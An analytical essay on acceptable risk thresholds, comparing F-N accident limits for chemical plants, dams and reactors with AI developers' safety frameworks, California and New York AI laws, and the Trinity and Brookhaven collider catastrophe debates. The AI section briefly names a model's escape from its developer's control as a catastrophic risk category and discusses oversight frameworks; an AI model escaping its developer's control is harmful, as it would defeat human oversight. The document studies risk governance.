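What agencies mean by risk is also hard to apply to a new experiment. According to Adler, they treat risk as a frequency, such as the share of exposed people who get cancer, and not as a degree of belief. A new experiment has no frequencies to use, only scientists' confidence that it is safe.

Adler accepts one possible defence of cut-offs. Nobody has time to examine every conceivable danger, so ignoring the least likely ones may be a sensible shortcut. (Some philosophers would ignore tiny probabilities even with unlimited time, to avoid paradoxes about enormous stakes.) But Adler knows of no good method for telling useful shortcuts from harmful ones, and he warns that shortcuts go wrong when the ignored outcomes are very different from the rest and their combined probability is large enough to matter. For extinction, the effort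 saved is small compared with what is at stake. Even at a probability of 1 in 107 million, the expected loss is $1 billion, so a $10 million safety review would be worth paying for if it had more than a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk.

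## Accident limits for chemical plants, dams and reactors, and the lack of one for advanced AI

Some regulators of chemical plants and dams limit both the risk to each person and societal risk, the probability that an activity kills many people in one event. They often write the limit on societal risk as an F-N line, which sets a maximum probability that falls as the number of deaths rises. Advanced AI has no such line, although some of the people building it think it could cause a catastrophe.

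### How an F-N line works

N is a number of deaths, and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. To find F for a chemical plant, analysts list the possible accidents and estimate how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. They add up the frequencies of those that would kill at least N. *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* (Neilson and Nicholls, 2021) describes roughly this procedure for British sites.

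Suppose an invented plant could have three kinds of accident. A fire that kills 2 people happens once in 1,000 years, an explosion that kills 20 happens once in 10,000 years, and a toxic cloud that kills 200 happens once in 200,000 years. The explosion and the cloud both kill at least 20 people, so F for 20 deaths is the sum of their frequencies, about 1 in 9,500 a year.

The regulator then sets the highest F it will accept for each N, usually with a formula such as

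F(N) = C / Nᵃ,

where C is the frequency allowed for accidents that kill one person or more. On a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten, this is a straight line with a slope of −a. The exponent a works as it did in the formula for the threshold probability, so with a slope of minus one the allowed frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, and with a slope of minus two it falls with their square.

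### A British line and a Dutch line

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. Under its benchmark, an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that the danger was barely tolerable after some improvements.

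The benchmark is a single point. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors, assumes that it lies on a line with a slope of minus one. Since 50 divided by 5,000 is 0.01, the line is F = 0.01 / N.

The Dutch reference value for industrial sites falls much faster. Engineers usually write it as F = 0.001 / N² for accidents that kill at least 10 people. The table applies both lines to the invented plant.

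| Deaths | Frequency at the plant | British line | Dutch reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | about 1 in 900 | 1 in 200 | none below 10 deaths |
| 20 or more | about 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 200 or more | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 million |

The plant easily meets the British line, but its risk is about 40 times the Dutch value for 20 deaths and 200 times the Dutch value for 200 deaths.

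Neither line is a strict legal limit. HSE described its benchmark as a guideline for inspectors to interpret with common sense. In guidance for inspectors that it has since withdrawn, HSE added that it did not enforce reductions in purely societal risk. In the 2000s, HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were above the benchmark. The 2001 document is now in the National Archives, but HSE is republishing its framework as web pages and does not intend to change the principles. Separate guidance for the industry is expected later in 2026, according to Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*.

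The Dutch call their line an "orientation value", and local authorities may depart from it if they can justify doing so. The country's new Environment and Planning Act relies more on "attention areas", where people indoors may not have enough protection from an accident with dangerous substances. According to Eerste Kamer's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a paper sent to the Dutch senate, these areas are meant to help local authorities make their own safety choices when they plan new buildings. The older approach also remains in use. A municipal text in the Gemeenteblad (2026) defines group risk as the yearly chance that at least 10 people die, and South Holland wrote the orientation value into its new policy rules, according to Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels externe veiligheid*.

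A British operator whose plant is below the line must still reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means taking any precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the notation of the Hand formula, the operator must take a precaution if

B < gPL,

where g is the allowed disproportion. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn document, puts g at 10 or more at the edge of the intolerable region and at 1 or 2 where the risk is nearly low enough to ignore. For example, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so a precaution that prevents 0.02 deaths over the life of a plant is worth £33,000. An operator near the intolerable region would have to pay up to £330,000 for it. The factor g resembles the multiple m that Adler would require in a theory of rights, except that g grows as the risk does.

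### Dams, reactors and airliners

HSE warned that its benchmark might not suit a burst dam, but American dam guidelines have the same slope. The Bureau of Reclamation, which manages large dams in the western United States, uses a guideline of about 0.001 expected deaths a year from a dam, which gives the line F = 0.001 / N. This line is ten times stricter than the British one at every number of deaths.

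Britain's best-known nuclear limits don't become stricter as the number of possible deaths rises, because they apply to individual risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. HSE has observed that individual limits rarely determine whether regulators act, since a hazard that reaches them usually causes enough public concern for regulators to intervene anyway.

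American aviation guidance sets lower probability limits for more severe failures, in steps. The limit per flight hour is 1 in 100,000 for a "major" failure, 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" one and 1 in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would prevent the aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely. The scale stops there, so a failure that would bring down an airliner has the same limit whether the airliner carries 100 people or 500.

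### Extending the lines to 8.2 billion deaths

HSE and the Dutch authorities never meant their accident limits to be extrapolated to human extinction, though the arithmetic is easy. HSE said its benchmark applies directly only to major industrial installations. Going from 50 deaths to 8.2 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 164 million.

| Line | Limit for 50 deaths or more | Limit for 8.2 billion deaths |
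|---|---|---|
| British, F = 0.01 / N | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 820 billion a year (about 10⁻¹²) |
| American dams, F = 0.001 / N | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 8.2 trillion a year (about 10⁻¹³) |
| Dutch, F = 0.001 / N² | 1 in 2.5 million a year | 1 in 6.7 × 10²² a year (about 10⁻²³) |

Natural risks do not meet any of these limits. In Posner's asteroid example, a strike that kills 1.5 billion people has a yearly chance of about 1 in 250,000, while the British line would allow 1 in 150 billion. It isn't absurd to set a stricter limit for human activities than nature meets. HSE regards an individual risk of one in a million a year as very low partly because it is 10,000 times smaller than the average person's yearly chance of dying. But the British line is about 600,000 times lower than the asteroid risk, and with a gap that large it is hard to believe that the line still reflects anybody's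 considered judgement about what is tolerable.

HSE also wrote that society regards some risks as unacceptable because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". If extinction is such a risk, the threshold is zero and no line is needed to set it. HSE made the remark while criticising decisions based only on costs and benefits, and did not say which consequences it meant.

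### Whether large accidents should count for more

The two slopes give limits that differ by a factor of about 80 billion for extinction, so the choice between them matters far more for extinction than for a chemical plant accident.

People who favour the steeper slope can argue that one explosion that kills a thousand people may also empty a town, close an industry and destroy confidence in the authorities. If this extra harm grows faster than the number of deaths, a proportional line allows large accidents too high a probability.

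Public concern depends on much besides the number of deaths, so people's dread of disasters, which a separate argument appeals to, is a poor guide to the slope. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The historical risk of such deaths was low, but after consulting the public the government introduced licences for adventure centres, a form of control it normally reserved for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants.

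The main objection to a steep slope is that it can lead a regulator to accept more deaths. Suppose a company is choosing between two designs for a plant. The first has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people, or 0.0001 expected deaths a year. The second has a 1 in 2 million yearly chance of an accident that kills 100, or 0.00005 expected deaths a year. The first just meets the Dutch value, while the second has five times the probability that the value allows for an accident of its size. A regulator who applied the value strictly would therefore choose the first design, which kills twice as many people on average.

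HSE moved away from extra weight for large accidents. Its guidance for inspectors explains that research had questioned "explicit mathematic scale aversion", and tells them to judge societal risk by expected deaths instead. The expected number of deaths a year is the sum of F(N) over every value of N:

E = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

For a site whose accidents follow the British line exactly and kill at most 1,000 people, E is about 0.075 expected deaths per year. The guidance gives the boundary as 75,000, which matches if HSE was counting deaths per million years. A slope of minus one is neutral about size in the sense that accidents killing between 100 and 1,000 people contribute about as many expected deaths as those killing between 1,000 and 10,000. With a slope of minus two, the larger accidents contribute about a tenth as much.

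Extinction is the strongest case for giving a large disaster extra weight, since nobody would be left to recover from it. But squaring the number of deaths is an arbitrary way to do this. It gives the death of everyone the weight of 6.7 × 10¹⁹ separate deaths, which is the world's population multiplied by itself, not an estimate of how many people might live in the future. Someone who wants to include future generations can count them directly and keep a slope of minus one.

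At this scale, the Dutch line's steep slope can also rule out projects that would save far more lives than they would be expected to take. For example, a research project might save 1,000 lives but have a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of causing extinction that year. Its expected toll among people now alive would be about 0.000008 deaths. The British line would allow the project, but the chance of extinction would be about 67 million times the Dutch limit.

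### AI frameworks that name a harm but no probability

After a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None of the companies stated what combination of probability and severity of harm it would accept. Meta scored highest on the criteria for defining a risk tolerance, at 22 per cent.

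Some AI companies say how large a harm they have in mind. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An F-N line would also limit how often a harm of a given size may occur, but these companies have not set such a limit.

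Most frameworks rely instead on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds show a harm is possible but often leave out the circumstances that make it likely, such as who wants to misuse the system. Without an estimate of the harm, it is difficult to judge how strong the safeguards should be.

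xAI also said that it may shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". That is close to the Model Penal Code's "substantial and unjustifiable", and Robinson's complaint about the Code applies to it too, since the words give an engineer little idea beforehand of how much risk is too much.

The numbers are missing for a good reason. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a disaster by breaking it down into smaller failures, a method that the American *Reactor Safety Study* first applied on a large scale in 1975. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that this method requires a list of the ways a system can fail, and that nobody can write one for a general-purpose AI system. They find no consensus on the best way to model the risks.

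This is a good reason for a company not to claim that its risk is below some figure, but a weaker reason not to set a limit at all. At Canvey Island, ministers could judge what risk was tolerable while analysts worked separately on how dangerous the site was. A company without a limit still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, and Stelling and colleagues note that outsiders then find it harder to examine that level or notice when it rises.

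### Marginal risk

Many developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, the difference between its risk and that of some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline might be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little risk. Anthropic rewrote that version in February 2026.

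It makes some sense to judge a new model by how much risk it adds to that of the models already in use. If a rival's model already gives terrorists all the help they could want, withholding a similar model protects nobody. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the total risk can keep growing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the models in use create a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and that companies accept a new model if it raises the chance by no more than a tenth. After 25 releases that each raise it by a tenth, the chance is about 1 in 92, although every company kept to its rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

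European transport regulators also apply a French principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as existing ones. This rule avoids the drift because it allows no increase in risk. A fixed limit on total risk would also avoid it.

### What the developers' own leaders expect

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes leaders of AI companies in its case for a worldwide halt. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk of xAI called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but neither statement includes a probability.

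Amodei's estimate doesn't specify a period. Spread over ten years, its lower end is about 1 per cent a year. The British line allows accidents at that frequency if they kill one person. If we extend the line to an accident that kills everyone, 1 per cent a year is about 8 billion times the limit.

This comparison needs three qualifications, which together do not come near to closing the gap. Amodei gave a personal estimate, not the result of a risk analysis. A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation might leave many survivors. He was also speaking of AI as a whole, while the British benchmark applies to one site at a time. If all AI developers together could take as much risk as 1,400 chemical sites, each exactly at the benchmark, their limit for extinction would be about 1 in 590 million a year. Even if Amodei's figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be thousands of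 times above that limit.

Scher and colleagues conclude that accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction is "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks". This seems right as a description of British practice, if the chance really is anywhere near 10 per cent. HSE does allow risks above its upper limits for exceptional reasons, and supporters of AI expect enormous benefits. But at $13 million a life, a 10 per cent chance of extinction has an expected cost of $10.7 quadrillion, or roughly ninety years of current world output. Even that is too low, because the $13 million figure is derived from small risks.

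### The laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the statute lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The figure of 50 people matches the British benchmark, but the law requires only that the risk be "material", where the benchmark sets a limit of 1 in 5,000. The same definition applies whether the risk is of 51 deaths or of the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive.

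New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 covered harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and prohibited releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's, but neither state set a maximum probability for such harm.

In California, developers can therefore set their own thresholds, and the state can fine them for breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If each life is valued at $13 million, that equals the expected loss from a 1 in 107 billion chance of human extinction.

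## The first atomic test and the Brookhaven collider: the probabilities physicists accepted

Physicists had no official limit to apply when they first had to ask whether their own work might kill everyone. Before the atomic test of July 1945, one of the project's leaders reportedly set his own limit at three in a million. In 1999, a committee reviewing the Brookhaven collider called the limits on the risk comfortable, although they did not rule out a 1 in 10,000 chance that the collider would destroy the Earth. The committee later withdrew the remark. Both disasters were probably impossible, but the episodes show how physicists reasoned about tiny chances of enormous harm.

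### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, about eight physicists were working on atomic weapons at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy made the surrounding air hot enough to react too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, reported the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, also in the group, did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He recalled this in a 1991 interview, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

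Teller later worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski and C. Marvin. Their study compares two rates. Reactions between nitrogen nuclei add energy to the hot air, while electrons in the air give off energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if

energy gained from reactions > energy lost as radiation.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that energetic nuclei react practically every time they touch. Even then, the calculated energy losses exceeded the energy gains at every temperature.

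The margin was thin at some temperatures: at more than 100 billion degrees, the losses exceeded the gains by a factor of less than three. But a bomb could not have made enough air that hot. The heated ball of air would have needed a radius of about 57 metres to retain a useful share of its heat, and heating it would have taken the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material. In a ball of air that large, the radiation would also have collided with hot electrons and carried off more of their energy.

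Bethe (1946) explained the matter to the public using more realistic temperatures. Bombs at the time heated the surrounding air or water to roughly 1 million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and even there the most likely reactions take millions of years. He calculated that water at 20 million degrees would lose heat at least 10²⁶ times faster than those reactions could supply it. The thin margin in the other study therefore applied only to temperatures about 100,000 times higher than a bomb could produce in the air.

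Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the fire to spread. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that air might burn in a more complicated way. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. The Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, dates their written report to April 1946, nine months after the test. Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the question beforehand. During the test, he worried only that a part he had helped to design might fail.

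### Compton's three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if calculations put the chance of disaster below three in a million. Buck reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which would mean about 770, but Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist who looked into the episode, also gives three in a million.

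Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, since the ignition study neither estimates the probability nor contains results from which to derive it. When Kent asked Bethe about the number in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". In the 1970s, Bethe had said instead that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts this because Compton seems never to have corrected an article that made him look willing to gamble with everyone's life.

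Other physicists' figures were no firmer. Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", Time magazine reported, but he later said there was "no chance whatever" of it. In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that measurements and calculations after the war had lowered the physicists' estimate of the chance from "one in a million" to "none at all, call it one in many trillions". These figures describe the physicists' confidence in an argument, and nobody obtained them by counting or by adding up the ways a bomb could go wrong.

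Compton's limit still matters as a threshold because he apparently believed the risk was real and close to it. Kent infers that Compton thought a three in a million chance of global catastrophe was about the most he could accept for the sake of the war. The Second World War killed perhaps 30,000 people a day on average, so ending it a day sooner might have saved more lives than the 7,000 expected deaths from a risk of that size. If we count only people then alive, the limit is not absurd. But Compton also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which implies a much lower limit. Germany had also surrendered two months before the test, so the bomb could no longer save anyone from the Nazis.

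Whether Compton was reckless depends on how much his beliefs count. Alexander and Ferzan would judge him by the probability he believed in and the benefits he expected. On Stark's view, if Bethe was right about where that probability came from, accepting a risk he had invented would not by itself make Compton reckless.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), the Brookhaven machine whose costs and benefits Posner calculated, smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In July 1999, shortly before it was due to start, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied and mentioned another danger, strangelets. He described such a disaster as "not plausible", but journalists still began calling.

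Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some theorists had suggested that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A strangelet is a small lump of this hypothetical matter. A positively charged strangelet would attract electrons and sit harmlessly in the surrounding material, much like an ordinary nucleus. But a negative strangelet would attract nuclei, which are positive, and absorb them. If it stayed negative as it grew, it could keep absorbing nuclei until it had consumed the Earth, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

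*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, a law review article, describes how Brookhaven responded. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the laboratory's director is said to have chosen a committee of four physicists, including Wilczek himself, who finished by the end of September. Their report, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999), in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, lists four conditions for a disaster:

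- Strange matter must be stable in large amounts.
- Very small lumps of it must last long enough to do damage.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei must be able to create such lumps.
- The lumps must be negatively charged.

Experts thought each of these scenarios unlikely. Strangelets should be fragile, for instance, and existing data suggested that more violent collisions were less likely to produce them. The committee considered these theoretical reasons sufficient, but it also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

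### What the Moon and the stars could rule out

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. They have struck the Moon for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter. If these collisions are similar enough to those in the collider, the Moon's survival limits how dangerous the collider can be.

Let p be the chance that one collision creates a dangerous strangelet. RHIC was to produce about n = 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. Let K be the number of comparable collisions on the Moon, reduced to allow for strangelets that would break up before they could do damage. If p were much larger than 1/K, cosmic rays would probably have destroyed the Moon. So P, the chance that the collider destroys the Earth, has a bound of roughly

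P < n / K.

The bound depends greatly on which natural collisions one treats as comparable. The figures in the table come from the committee's revised report, published after Kent criticised the original. The last column gives each bound multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

| Collisions on the Moon treated as comparable | K | Bound on P | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
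| Iron with iron, at lower energy | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Gold-like nuclei with iron, at lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron with iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei with iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 | 6 billion |

A bound of 1 gives no information, since no probability can exceed 1. The Moon's survival therefore places no useful limit on the risk if we count only the collisions most like those at RHIC. Busza and colleagues preferred the top row, because they thought strangelets were more likely at lower energies and considered iron a reasonable substitute for gold.

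In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, the CERN physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) identified another weakness in the lunar argument. Two beams meet head-on in the collider, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest. If a cosmic ray produced the same strangelet by hitting the stationary Moon, the strangelet would move at nearly the speed of light and break up when it hit something. The physicists found a closer match to the collider in space, where two cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on.

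Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift among the gas that forms new stars. By the team's calculation, a star like the Sun would contain 10¹⁶p of them on average after ten billion years. A galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, so strangelets would destroy about

2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁶p / 10¹⁰ = 2.5 × 10¹⁶p

stars a year in each galaxy. Each would explode rather like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and the team assumed that strangelets could cause at most half that many, or 0.0025 a year. That makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. Over ten years of collisions, the chance of disaster is then below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. A slower catastrophe, which might take up to a billion years to destroy the Earth, had a weaker bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

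Busza and colleagues acknowledged in their revised report that even this argument has a gap. A strangelet that lasted only a fraction of a second could start growing inside the collider's surroundings, but in space it would decay long before a star formed. They considered this scenario highly contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

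### "A comfortable margin of error"

In the first version of their report, Busza and colleagues gave weaker lunar bounds, which Kent calculates as 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the two middle rows of the table. They described these cases as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". At the 10⁻⁴ bound, the expected toll is 600,000 deaths.

Kent later guessed that they had gone wrong by starting with a value of p at which RHIC would create about one dangerous strangelet, making disaster likely. At that value, cosmic rays would have created about 10,000 surviving strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of still being there would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore does rule out that the collider would probably destroy the Earth. But if the chance of disaster is only 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have created one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on average, and its chance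 of surviving would be e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. That is too high for the Moon's survival to rule out a risk of this size.

The same calculation shows that the bounds in the table favour the collider. Rejecting a value of p with 95 per cent confidence requires that the Moon would have received three strangelets on average at that value, since the chance of it receiving none would then be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. At that confidence level, each of the first three bounds is three times higher.

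Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If p is exactly 10⁻¹⁹, the collider would produce one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, which gives a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

Busza and colleagues removed their reassuring remarks after Kent wrote to them. Their revised version relied mainly on theory, and in it they declined to say what probability would be acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, but as he understood it, the American government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. He found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original in April 2003.

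He also objected to leaving the question to physicists chosen by the laboratories. The Department of Energy, which owned Brookhaven, helped fund the research of all four committee members, and a delay at RHIC could have helped its competitor, CERN. This doesn't show that anyone was insincere, but the fact that capable people made such a large mistake in public is a good argument for Kent's proposal that laboratories agree on an acceptable risk beforehand and bring in experts with no stake in the experiment.

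### From a bound to 120 deaths

Most people accept a 1 in 50 million chance of death without thinking about it. Kent compares this to an American's yearly chance of being killed by a shark. But across six billion people, the same chance amounts to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He guesses that most people would accept no more than about ten deaths.

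Kent relies on two principles to compare a certain loss with a small chance of a much larger one. A society that dislikes risk considers a gamble at least as bad as its average outcome, and losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN team, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

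A contractualist could partly agree with de Rújula, since nobody's risk is greater than their risk from sharks. But de Rújula, as Kent reports his objection, gives no reason to ignore the number of people at risk. Kent's principles also leave out the possibility that the deaths of all N people would be less than N times as bad as one death. Hardly anyone believes that, and people who care about future generations believe the deaths would be more than N times as bad.

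A better objection is that 2 × 10⁻⁸ is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. Suppose that 3,000 people try a new food and none of them falls ill. The chance that it makes any one person ill is probably below 1 in 1,000, because if the chance were that high, a trial of this size would produce at least one illness about 95 per cent of the time. But giving the same number of people a glass of water would produce the same bound, though water is harmless. The supernova argument likewise shows only that a larger risk would have left traces, which is consistent with a risk of zero. Kent notes that if current theory is right, the risk was exactly zero.

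The 120 deaths are therefore the most RHIC could be expected to cause if the assumptions behind the bound hold, not the number anyone expected. Parson's $10 million estimate of the cost of the same risk is also a maximum, because he treated this bound as if it were the probability.

Kent multiplies the bound anyway because he is asking whether the bound alone justifies going ahead. His test is whether people would be content to proceed if they knew the risk was exactly as large as the bound. This is the right test of the claim both teams made in 1999, that evidence from space was sufficient by itself. It is too strict for deciding whether to run RHIC, because the theoretical arguments count as well.

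Suppose, with invented figures, that a physicist is 99.9 per cent sure that theory rules out dangerous strangelets, and thinks that if theory is wrong, the chance of disaster is 2 × 10⁻⁸. The overall chance is then 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which gives 0.12 expected deaths. Kent warns that one can't simply combine the arguments like this, because the evidence from space also relies on theory. If physicists are wrong about strangelets, they may also be wrong about how many would have reached the stars. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), lists several ways this could happen.

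### Kent's thresholds

Kent first considers when a risk is too small to matter. If killing one person for certain is not negligible, then a chance of killing six billion is negligible only if it is well below one in six billion, or about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound from supernovae is over a hundred times too high. The best lunar bound is low enough only if one regards 0.12 expected deaths as negligible.

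He then looks for a threshold consistent with existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board had set objectives for the disposal of solid radioactive waste. For the people most exposed, it required the yearly risk of serious harm to health to stay below 1 in 100,000, and expected operators to keep reducing it until it was below one in a million. It also set a limit of one in a million a year for rare natural events that could cause serious harm. Kent takes about five deaths as typical of such an accident. Keeping the expected deaths the same gives

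10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

a year for killing everyone. Because he thinks people should be averse to risk, he concludes that an acceptable bound must be far below that.

The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ again comes from the proportional rule, and it depends on which policy one chooses to match. Applying the British line for industrial sites to the whole world, as in the previous section, gives about 10⁻¹² a year, which is a thousand times looser. The Board also wrote its limits to protect particular people living near a waste site, not to limit total deaths. Kent has shown that the safety claims of 1999 were far out of line with radiation policy, but the exact figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is less well supported.

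So far he has counted only people now alive. To include later generations, he supposes that ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the billion years it has left, each for a hundred years:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives.

This is about ten million times the present population, so the threshold falls by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year. Kent calls the calculation crude. It assumes that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting that long, but it leaves out people who might live on other planets.

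Kent supports counting future lives by noting that the Board wanted future people to have at least as much protection as people alive today. This support is weaker than it seems, because the Board was protecting people who will exist from radiation that might harm them, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing. Kent admits it is unclear who bears this loss. He suggests asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the Earth habitable. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so someone who answers yes probably gives great weight to future lives, while someone who answers no has little reason to require a probability below 10⁻¹⁵.

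### Whether such strict limits are reasonable

Kent's critics complained that he considered the possible harm from a risk but not the benefits of taking it. He partly agrees. He still thinks people would have refused to accept 120 deaths even with the benefits of RHIC in mind. But he allows that weighing benefits might show 10⁻¹⁵ to be too strict, because basic research has some chance, perhaps a small one, of leading to a discovery that saves a great many lives. He adds that such an argument could show only that the risk was justified, whereas the laboratories had claimed that it was negligible.

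With Posner's $400 million as the collider's net benefit, $13 million as the value of a life and six billion lives at stake, the Hand formula gives a threshold probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ for the whole ten years. The supernova bound is four times that threshold, while the best lunar bound is well below it. Using Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives lowers the threshold to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Spread over ten years, that is still about 300,000 times higher than the radiation standard of 10⁻²² a year. The radiation standard is so strict because it describes a risk small enough to leave alone, and people may reasonably accept a larger risk for something valuable. At $13 million a life, a 10⁻¹⁵ yearly chance of killing six billion people has an expected cost of $78 a year.

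Another complaint was that nobody could meet such limits, so they would end collider experiments and much else. Kent thought this premature, because waste regulators already worked with risks of one in a million, and physicists could almost certainly have lowered the risk bounds for RHIC a great deal with more theoretical work and a cautious programme of preliminary experiments. He accepted that strict limits would delay or prevent some interesting research.

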